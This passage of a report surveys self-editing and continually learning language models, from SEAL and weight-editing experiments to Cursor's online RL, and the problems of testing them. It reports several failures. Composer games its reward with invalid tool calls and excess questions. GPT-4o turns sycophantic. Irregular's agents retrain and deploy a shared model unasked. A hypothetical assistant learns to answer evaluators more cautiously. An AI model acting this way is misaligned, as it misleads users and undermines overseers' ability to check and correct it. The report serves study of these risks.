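Titans and Hope use every token as training material. In SEAL, the method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own training material. SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage, and ordinary gradient descent then trains an adapter on that text. The outer loop rewards the model for writing useful self-edits. Lampinen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on inferences it had written, but without this outer loop.

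For the outer loop, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They then trained the model to write more texts like the best one. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B gave these results on new passages:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
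| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could use. Training on SEAL's text worked only slightly better than training on GPT-4.1's text, but GPT-4.1 was a much stronger model, and SEAL matched it by learning which statements helped.

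On ARC puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. A Llama model with 1 billion weights succeeded in 72.5% of cases, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% when it was only given the examples in its input. These figures come from eight test puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues selected because a model of this size could solve them with well-chosen training.

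SEAL can learn from a single passage, but it first needs many other passages to learn how to write a good self-edit. In most of the tests, the model started from the same weights for each passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though the model did not collapse. The outer loop had rewarded only learning the current passage, and they suggest also penalizing updates that damage earlier knowledge. Testing one self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds, because it meant training and questioning a new copy of the model.

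### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

SEAL's model chooses the training text, but gradient descent still determines how each weight changes. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2 November 2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra could choose the weight changes itself. Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights whose reasoning is known to often get stuck in a loop.

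In a first round, 85 of 96 answers reached the 32,768-token limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work. Astra could read and change the small model's weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times on practice problems, without using gradients. It traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal state and reduced the output of layers 15 and 19 along that direction. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

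| Test of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that reached the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The rise on IFEval shows that the edit also helped outside mathematics. But Astra removed an obstacle and probably taught the model no new mathematics, as Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. The MIT group's own comparison supports this objection. Google's Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and the best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

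Goedecke also thinks a good human researcher could have done everything Astra did. In one demonstration, Astra read the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network without any tools and identified the game as Breakout. The network's inputs were labelled grid squares, and Goedecke used just three lines of code to map which squares the first layer responded to. For Breakout, the map shows the player's row along the bottom. This weakens the claim that the skill is superhuman, but a model that can do a good researcher's work on another model's weights would still be very important.

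The MIT group released complete logs of its experiments. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises this but finds the eight experiments uneven. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems the researchers designed. Hindustan Times notes that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who thinks Astra probably has the skill only because its training included reports of people doing similar experiments.

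### A model works on its own weights

Takehi and colleagues suggested a model that edits itself as future work. Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. One copy of the model edits a second copy that starts with identical weights. During a session the edits affect only the second copy, which is the one being tested, so a bad edit cannot damage the reasoning of the copy that made it.

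Before a session, the model answers 256 practice math problems and receives its graded answers. At each turn, it can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, have its original and edited versions answer practice problems, or read its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. It may run its weights up to 20 times and its code up to 200 times. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor.

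The Python workspace has gradients switched off and blocks any code that computes them or runs an optimiser. It also blocks some edits that could raise the score without repairing anything, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number, which would act like a change in how randomly the model picks its words. The model's instructions also forbid edits that make it stop thinking early regardless of the problem. Without gradients or an optimiser, the model has to write its own code to produce each new value and test whether the value helps.

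To test an edit, the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of answers the edited version gets right minus the share the original gets right. If the original solves a problem in four of eight attempts and the edited version in five, $d_i$ is 0.125. For $m$ problems, the estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat\delta)^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

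Pairing the answers removes much of the variation caused by differences in problem difficulty, but some chance remains because even the same weights with the same seed can produce different answers on two runs. Fan and colleagues therefore fixed a stricter test in advance for the final evaluation. They used 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers to each. They then randomly flipped the signs of the $d_i$ 100,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gain as large as the observed one.

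One session shows how the model worked. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it failed to stop. It first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, and its tests mostly showed harm. It then moved to layer 8, calculated the average difference between 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and scaled this to a direction $u$ of length 1. In two matrices of that layer, it changed each $W$ to

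$$W - 0.05\,uu^\top W$$

If the matrix's output along $u was 2, it is now 1.9, and its output at right angles to $u$ stays the same. This edit did better than the original in all three of the model's tests. On the 490 new problems, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. Chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about 4% of the time.

### Why the score rose to 63.8%

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. They reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not read, and tested its chosen edit once on 256 of them. After receiving the result, the model could submit the edit or withdraw it. It could also compare up to four edits at once. Two sessions under an earlier version of these rules had produced no submission.

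The model withdrew in five of the next eight sessions. In three of these, it had rejected every edit it tried, and in the other two, it had gained only 0.2 points on the reserved problems, well within the margin of error. In session 1, it submitted an edit that raised accuracy on the 490 problems to 57.8%, which was not a significant improvement. Its edits in sessions 2 and 8 raised accuracy to 61.3% and 63.8%, gains far too large to be due to chance.

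The edited model seems to have improved at finishing its answers rather than at mathematics. An answer scores zero if the model reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens before finishing it. The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers divided by the share that finished within the limit.

| Model | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
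| Session 2's edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Session 8's edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The accuracy of finished answers hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from the model finishing more answers. This is still useful to someone who wants the answers, and it was the aim of the model's edit. The result resembles the MIT one, in which an edit let a model use mathematics it had already learned.

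Session 8's edit was also simple. Of the 64 layers in Qwen3.5-27B, 48 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text. As in Titans, each layer updates this summary token by token with a correction and a decay, which makes older content fade. The edit added 0.5 to a setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 layers. According to the model, this made the summaries fade faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. A person who tried a few values of this setting might have found the same improvement. Fan and colleagues did not compare the model with such a search, so it is hard to know how much the model's reasoning contributed.

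The paper reports that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. Its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3% and 63.8%, but every session started from the original weights. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the check compared it only with the original model. If session 8 had come first, accuracy would have jumped to 63.8% and then fallen when the next edit replaced it. Three unrelated results would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. Nobody has yet shown that the edited model could start a second session and improve itself again.

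The check on reserved problems was also a poor measure of an edit's quality. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, but one gained 0.5 points on the final problems and the other gained 6.6. The check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the limit on the final problems, which may explain part of the difference.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to help, the model may be bad at editing, or the fault may have no simple repair. To tell which, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew had a simple repair. They overwrote eight rows of a matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal values. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems, while the original solved 58.5%. They then gave the undamaged model access to the copy and told it only that some values had been corrupted, as might happen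 in a hardware fault.

The model initially identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage, and its first edits made things worse. It then calculated the ratio of the largest value to the median in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. After the model capped all values at 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others, the copy solved 33.0% of the problems.

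Editing the 19 healthy matrices made the repair worse. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%, close to the original's score and 22 points higher than with all the edits. The model submitted the extra edits because its tests compared the repair with a copy that solved nothing, and almost any partial repair looks good by that standard.

The repair also worked for images, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics problems. Across six image tests, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%. This is good evidence that the model had repaired the underlying fault instead of fitting its edit to the practice problems. The repaired rows did not resemble the original ones, but their values were small enough to do little harm.

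The experiment is further from self-repair than it may sound, because a healthy model did the repairing. The fault was also easy to see once the model calculated the right statistic. Fan and colleagues had tried noise 20 and 60 times as spread out as normal, but it hardly harmed the model. A fault that is both subtle and harmful would therefore be a different and probably harder test.

In these early sessions, the model's code could open other files, including the record of the damage. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs and found none that had opened a weight file, a damage record or a test problem. They sealed the workspace for the later sessions, which used the reserved problems. Their framework also had a fault. In one session the model decided to withdraw its edit, but the framework did not run the code to remove it, so the edit stayed on disk.

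### How the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller Qwen3.5 models. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits. About 90% of its code runs failed, and at one point it wrote that it was a text model with no actual weights to change.

The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. In 17 tests, its edited version solved no problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. It still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and vectors, and it undid the edits only at the end of the session.

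The 9-billion-weight model also made mostly random changes, but it submitted them. Its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer became garbled text that ran to the token limit. It had tested its edits only on problems that the original model got wrong, so the tests could show gains but not losses. A developer makes the same mistake by checking only whether a correction worked. None of the three smaller models repaired its damaged copy either.

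Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Only the largest model, with 27 billion weights, used its test results to decide what to do next. But it had twelve complete sessions on its own weights, while each smaller model had just one. Its successful sessions also used the shorter limit of 4,096 tokens, which made tests faster, and most of them had the reserved problems and the option to compare several edits at once. In its one session with the same token limit as the smaller models, it also withdrew its edit.

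### Could it learn from one mistake?

A single correction would not have been enough for any of these edits. The model began with 256 graded answers and could generate many more for its tests. Its gains also came from removing a general fault, so the experiment does not show whether the model could store a new fact, such as which package tool a team uses, as human-designed methods like ROME try to do.

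An edit lasts as long as someone keeps using the edited weights, and it adds no computation to each answer. It is unknown whether an edit would survive the next one, since no session built on an earlier one. There is also little evidence about how the edits affect other abilities. Fan and colleagues tested the repair on images, but they tested the edits that improved the original model only on mathematics. They did not check whether those edits changed the model's refusals, programming ability or factual knowledge. A setting that makes a running summary fade faster in 48 layers could plausibly affect how well a model remembers the beginning of a long document.

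The study is a preprint, and the Rio Times reported on 26 November 2026, in an article its automated newsroom produced, that it had found no independent replication. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-made model before use, after tests of both its safety and its performance. Because each edit is a short piece of code, that person could read it and undo it. However, a reviewer who reads session 8's edit, "add 0.5 in 48 layers", would learn very little about how the model's behavior will change.

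### Agents that retrain the model they run on

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes agents that changed their own weights without being asked to, whereas Fan and colleagues had asked their model to do so. One open model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application had to translate requests into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system work. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service, so future copies of the agent would also run on the changed model.

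This was an ordinary engineering solution, and nothing in the report implies that the agent wanted to change itself. The agent had the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. This access made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning, while an obvious fix in the application's code made them less likely to. Capable models sometimes proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task suggested it, though they completed the whole process less reliably.

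The update that made the repair could also change the model in other ways. In Irregular's experiments, an updated model reproduced sensitive information from its training data without access to the source, and in another case the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both kinds of change reached every service that used the shared model. It may be reasonable to let a coding agent train a model, or to let it deploy one, but an agent that can do both can replace the shared model before anyone has tested the new one. Irregular therefore recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify the model, and requiring separate approval before deploying the modified version.

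## A coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, changes the weights of models that people are already using. It collects users' reactions to a model, trains on them and replaces the model with the new version, sometimes several times a day. Cursor's engineers designed this loop and test each version before release, unlike Irregular's agents, which retrained a shared model without being asked to. All the figures on Cursor come from the company's own posts, which give no margins of error.

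### Learning when to suggest nothing

The first model Cursor retrained on its users' reactions was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing. These reactions provide the reward for training, so nobody has to grade the code. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

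Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

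Training follows the policy gradient, a formula for how the average reward $J$ changes with the weights:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. Each step makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

A single reaction is weak evidence of whether a suggestion was worth showing. Tab should show a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance, because the average reward is positive, at 0.05. But users reject such suggestions 70% of the time, and each rejection trains the model against showing them. It takes about 340 reactions before the average reward is two standard errors above zero. Cursor can collect that many almost at once, but one programmer may never see 340 suggestions of the same kind.

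The formula also requires actions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each version to get the data for the next step. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. (This makes the training on-policy, which also tended to reduce forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.)

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it is little evidence that Tab had become better at predicting code.

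### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding projects. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and described how Cursor trains Composer on real users' reactions.

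Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. The post doesn't give the full reward formula, though part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. Cursor then runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. The new versions go to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

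GitHub works more slowly on a feature similar to Tab. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, and each goes through offline tests, use by GitHub's own staff, and an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users. Cursor has run A/B tests too, and reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
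| Response time | −10.3% |

The first two gains are small, and both measures are only rough signs of quality. Faulty code can stay in a project for months before anyone finds the fault. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether training rewarded Composer for these same measures. If it did, some improvement on them would be expected.

### What happens to one programmer's correction

Suppose the programmer whose team uses pnpm works with Composer and undoes an npm installation. Her reaction doesn't change the model's weights right away. The model stays frozen until the next release, so it can make the same mistake in a new session. Her reaction goes into a batch with those of other users. If most of the projects in the batch use npm, the next version may choose npm even more often, and it replaces the old version for everyone, including her.

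Pooled training can teach a model what works across many projects. The model might learn to check which package tool a project already uses before installing anything, which would help this programmer and many others. But pooled training can't teach it that her team prefers pnpm, because the same weights serve teams that don't, so she still needs a stored note for that.

A release every five hours, built automatically from recent use, blurs the line that Pacchiardi and colleagues draw between new releases and continual learning.

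### Avoiding penalties without doing the work

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases. In one, Composer, which calls tools to read files or run commands, learned to make invalid calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a penalty by making one on a task it would probably fail. Training made these calls more common until Cursor began counting them as failures.

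In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward similarly made showing nothing the best choice when the user would probably reject a suggestion. Cursor wanted that behaviour from Tab, but an agent that keeps asking questions gets no work done. Any one of the questions might have been sensible, so the problem was visible only in the falling share of responses that contained edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

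Simulated training has the same weakness. Cursor reports that when Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature in an exercise, it recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are less likely to succeed when real people need the work done. This depends on the reward capturing what users want, as they acknowledge, and a model can also please its users while serving them badly.

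### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattering or agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

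OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

An invented example shows how a change in weighting can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training now favours it, even though neither reward has changed and users' approval is still useful information.

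The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it. The A/B test was unlikely to correct the reward, since both relied on people's immediate reactions. OpenAI had earlier attributed the problem, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that a plan is brilliant, but that rating won't reflect any regret they feel a month later.

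The release reached everyone on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

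### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

In OpenAI's next case, which took months to understand, models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. A reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style also tended to favour creature words. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on this reward in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

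The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses to people who had not chosen Nerdy. During training, OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

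This resembles the interference in the two-weight model. A language model probably uses much of the same machinery to write metaphors with the Nerdy instructions as without them. The habit then grew stronger because OpenAI used some of the models' answers, including ones with goblins, as examples for fine-tuning the next model.

People were the first to notice the habit, which had not lowered any test score or made any training measure jump. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen several mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI found the connection with Nerdy only after the increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

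In March 2026, OpenAI retired Nerdy. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore gave its coding agent, Codex, an instruction to avoid them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and appeared twice in the prompt.

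A goblin in a metaphor is harmless, but the same mechanism could spread something that matters more and is harder to search for than a word, such as a tendency to agree with users. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the episode as a case where changing one tendency inadvertently changed another.

### OpenClaw-RL learns from ordinary conversation

Cursor and OpenAI pool reactions from very large numbers of people. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that can update a model from the conversations of a few users, or just one. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer, but the model runs on a server that also trains it.

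A second copy of the model, the judge, reads what happens after each answer and scores the answer +1 if the user moves on or thanks the assistant, −1 if the user asks for a correction, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. When the user's reply shows how the answer should have differed, the judge also writes a short hint, such as "check the file first". The model with the hint in its input then serves as a teacher for the model without it, as in the self-distillation experiments.

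A bad hint can make the teacher so different from the student that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most probable next tokens least. The system also limits how strongly the teacher can push any token. It trains after every 16 examples, and the assistant stays available during training.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted solutions to maths homework that didn't look as if an AI had written them, with no bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm ones with phrases like "well done!". Every session opened with a fixed message that did not mention these wishes. A user counted as satisfied once the model's first answer met the wish in three sessions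 in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights. Mem0 is the memory system that retrieves stored notes.

| Simulated user | One shared model, retrained | Separate models, retrained | Separate assistants with Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

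Combining the two signals worked best. With a shared model, it took about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14 with only scores and 30 with only hints. Even a preference as simple as "no bold text" took many sessions to learn, so this is far from learning from one correction.

Sharing a model helped all three users. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the users' wishes are related, but the reason may be simpler. The users worked at the same time, so when each had held about ten sessions, the shared model had probably trained on about thirty. The users also never disagreed about the same request. The opening message shows whether the task is to solve, grade or encourage, so one model can learn a different style for each. If two students sent identical opening messages and only one liked numbered lists, no shared model could reliably satisfy both without more information.

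With separate models, retraining was no faster on average than Mem0, and clearly slower for the student. Retraining does avoid loading notes into every session. But a user can read and delete a note, which is impossible with a change spread over 4 billion weights.

The study does not report whether the personal assistant changed in other ways, such as becoming worse at maths or no longer using lists where they help. The instructions printed for the simulation also contradict the main description of the experiment, because they describe a student who wants to learn the method and must not ask the AI to hide its help.

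If the main description is right, the reward trained the coding assistant to help a student hide the use of AI. The system worked as designed, because it treats a satisfied user as a success. With a shared model, the teaching assistant who graded the homework was using, and helping to train, the same weights that had been trained to hide the student's use of AI. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious feedback could poison a model and that a personal model may contain private information.

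### Undoing an update that everyone shares

Rollback means putting an earlier checkpoint back into use. It worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI had a recent version without the problem and every user could return to it. It was much less useful against the goblin habit, which had grown over several generations of models. Returning to a model without the habit would have meant giving up the newer models' other improvements, and the next model would have learned the habit again from the same rewards and data.

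Frequent retraining makes this harder. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to be sure that GPT-4o had a problem. A company releasing a new version every five hours would have put out nine or ten more by then, each trained partly on people's reactions to flattering answers. It would have to return to the last good checkpoint and discard the data it had collected since. The rollback would not help people who had already followed bad advice.

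Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss small losses that add up. If every release lowered some ability by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison would show it. After 100 releases, or about three weeks at Cursor's fastest rate, the loss would be 10 points. Developers could detect the loss by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one.

In a staged release, a few people get the new version first, which limits the damage from any fault that shows up quickly. It protects least against faults that users like, or that affect few of them. If 1% of users get much worse answers, the average over all users hardly changes.

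Human reviewers can notice things that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but this helps only if their judgement can stop a release. Reviewers can't spend days with each version when a new one arrives every five hours. At that speed, they would do better to examine the rewards and trends between versions, which is how Cursor caught the problem with clarifying questions.

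### When each user's copy learns separately

Giving each user a separate copy of the model keeps some kinds of damage from spreading. A malicious user can spoil only their own copy, and rewarding goblin metaphors in one person's copy can't make everyone else's copies use them. The programmer's copy could learn to use pnpm without affecting teams that use npm.

The checks used on a shared release become much weaker when each user has their own copy, though. If a million people each have a copy that updates daily, there are a million new versions a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every step when it adapts often and differently for each user. An A/B test needs groups of people using the same version. With one user per version, the developer can only compare the old and new copies on the same requests, and has far fewer reactions with which to tell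 a bad update from chance.

User complaints also stop exposing flattery when each user has a personal copy of the model. Users who disliked GPT-4o's flattery alerted OpenAI to a fault that affected everyone, including those who enjoyed it. A personal copy that learns to flatter does so because its user responds well, so the only person who sees its answers is the one least likely to object. Rolling back that copy would remove the flattery, but also anything useful it had learned since the flattery began.

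Cursor is exploring a middle option, versions of Composer for particular organisations. A company with several hundred programmers produces far more reactions than one person, and a few of its engineers could try each version before the others receive it. Such a model could learn that the whole company uses pnpm, although adding a line to a shared instruction file would give it that information by the next session.

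## Testing a system that keeps learning after release

Before releasing a model, developers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Government institutes sometimes run their own tests. All these tests cover a single checkpoint, and everyone relies on the results for every user until the next version. This is reasonable while the weights stay fixed and nothing carries over between conversations. In their May 2026 paper on levels of adaptation, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that it stops being reasonable once systems learn in use. Evaluators would then have to study how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release.

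Two copies of such a system can be identical on release day and behave differently a month later, because their users gave them different experiences. Comparing their internal states is impractical, since a state can include billions of weights and thousands of notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise each state as a behavioural profile, which consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse or tell the truth). The path of this profile over time is the system's behavioural trajectory. But a copy can become more dangerous without its profile changing, for example by memorising a customer's password or gaining permission to send email.

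Fazl Barez, who co-wrote the paper, had described the problem in January 2026 in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, using an invented coding assistant. Evaluators find that the assistant refuses to write malware. After release, some users object and explain that they are security professionals, which is usually true. Training on user satisfaction teaches the assistant to give in when people push back, so it gives in to dishonest users too. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously, which would make later tests misleading as well. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Barez reports no experiments.

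### Counting the versions

One shared model updated every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, goes through about 1,750 versions a year. A million copies that learn separately and update once a day produce 365 million. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan says the difficulty of the problem depends on the number of models, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, updated every minute. That produces 263 million versions a year, so 500 models updated every minute can be nearly as hard to keep up with as a million updated daily.

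Fan and colleagues wanted a person to approve every model that edits itself. Even at one minute each, which is too little time for anyone to judge a model, 365 million approvals would take about 3,000 people working full-time for a year.

With one shared model, a company could run quick tests on every version and thorough ones on a few. If a thorough test takes five days, 24 newer versions will have appeared by the time the results arrive. One thorough test a week would cover about one version in 34.

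With a million copies, evaluators would have to test a random sample. If they test $n$ copies and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all copies have it. For a daily sample of 3,000, that limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 copies. Over a year this takes 1.1 million tests, which cover 0.3% of all versions. A fault in only 50 copies has a 14% chance of showing up in one day's sample. If the fault persists and evaluators draw a new sample every day, the chance of catching it within a month rises to 99%, but by then people have been using the faulty copies for weeks. These chances also depend on the test being able to detect the fault.

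*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that, in experiments on agents that store what they learn, failures to retain earlier abilities were concentrated in a small number of learning histories. Evaluators would therefore need to look at the worst-performing copies in a sample as well as the average.

Another option is to retest a copy when some measure shows that it has changed a lot, but choosing the measure is difficult. Suppose a copy used to refuse a dangerous request with probability 0.99 and now does so with probability 0.10. On that request, the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is 3.8. If the copy answers 999 other requests as before, the average over all 1,000 is only 0.004. A harmless change in tone could easily produce a larger average. Developers who relied on the average would then retest the harmless copy and miss the dangerous one, so they would also need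 to track safety-related requests separately.

The retest can be wrong too. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, checks made before accepting an update agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Accepting fewer updates led to fewer visible setbacks, but it did not make the judgements more accurate. Rejecting an update is also risky, because the agent may keep following an obsolete rule when the rules of a task change.

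Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Unlike sampling, such a limit would apply to every copy. But the size of a weight change predicts changes in behaviour poorly, so the limit would need a better measure of distance. Some drift is also desirable. As *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out, laws and social norms change, so the behaviour that developers want from a model changes too.

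### Mapping and forecasting behaviour

Since testing after every update is infeasible, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two tasks for evaluators. One is to map the behavioural profiles a system can reach and estimate how likely it is to reach each one. The other is to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change from its current state. They expect the map to help most with ordinary use, because it shows how often normal experiences lead to bad behaviour. Forecasting matters more against an attacker, who might send a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions to gradually weaken a copy's refusals.

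Evaluators would draw the map by building a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use. They can write the inputs to test specific conditions and attacks, use simulated people who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch learning off, test each copy, and then let it resume learning.

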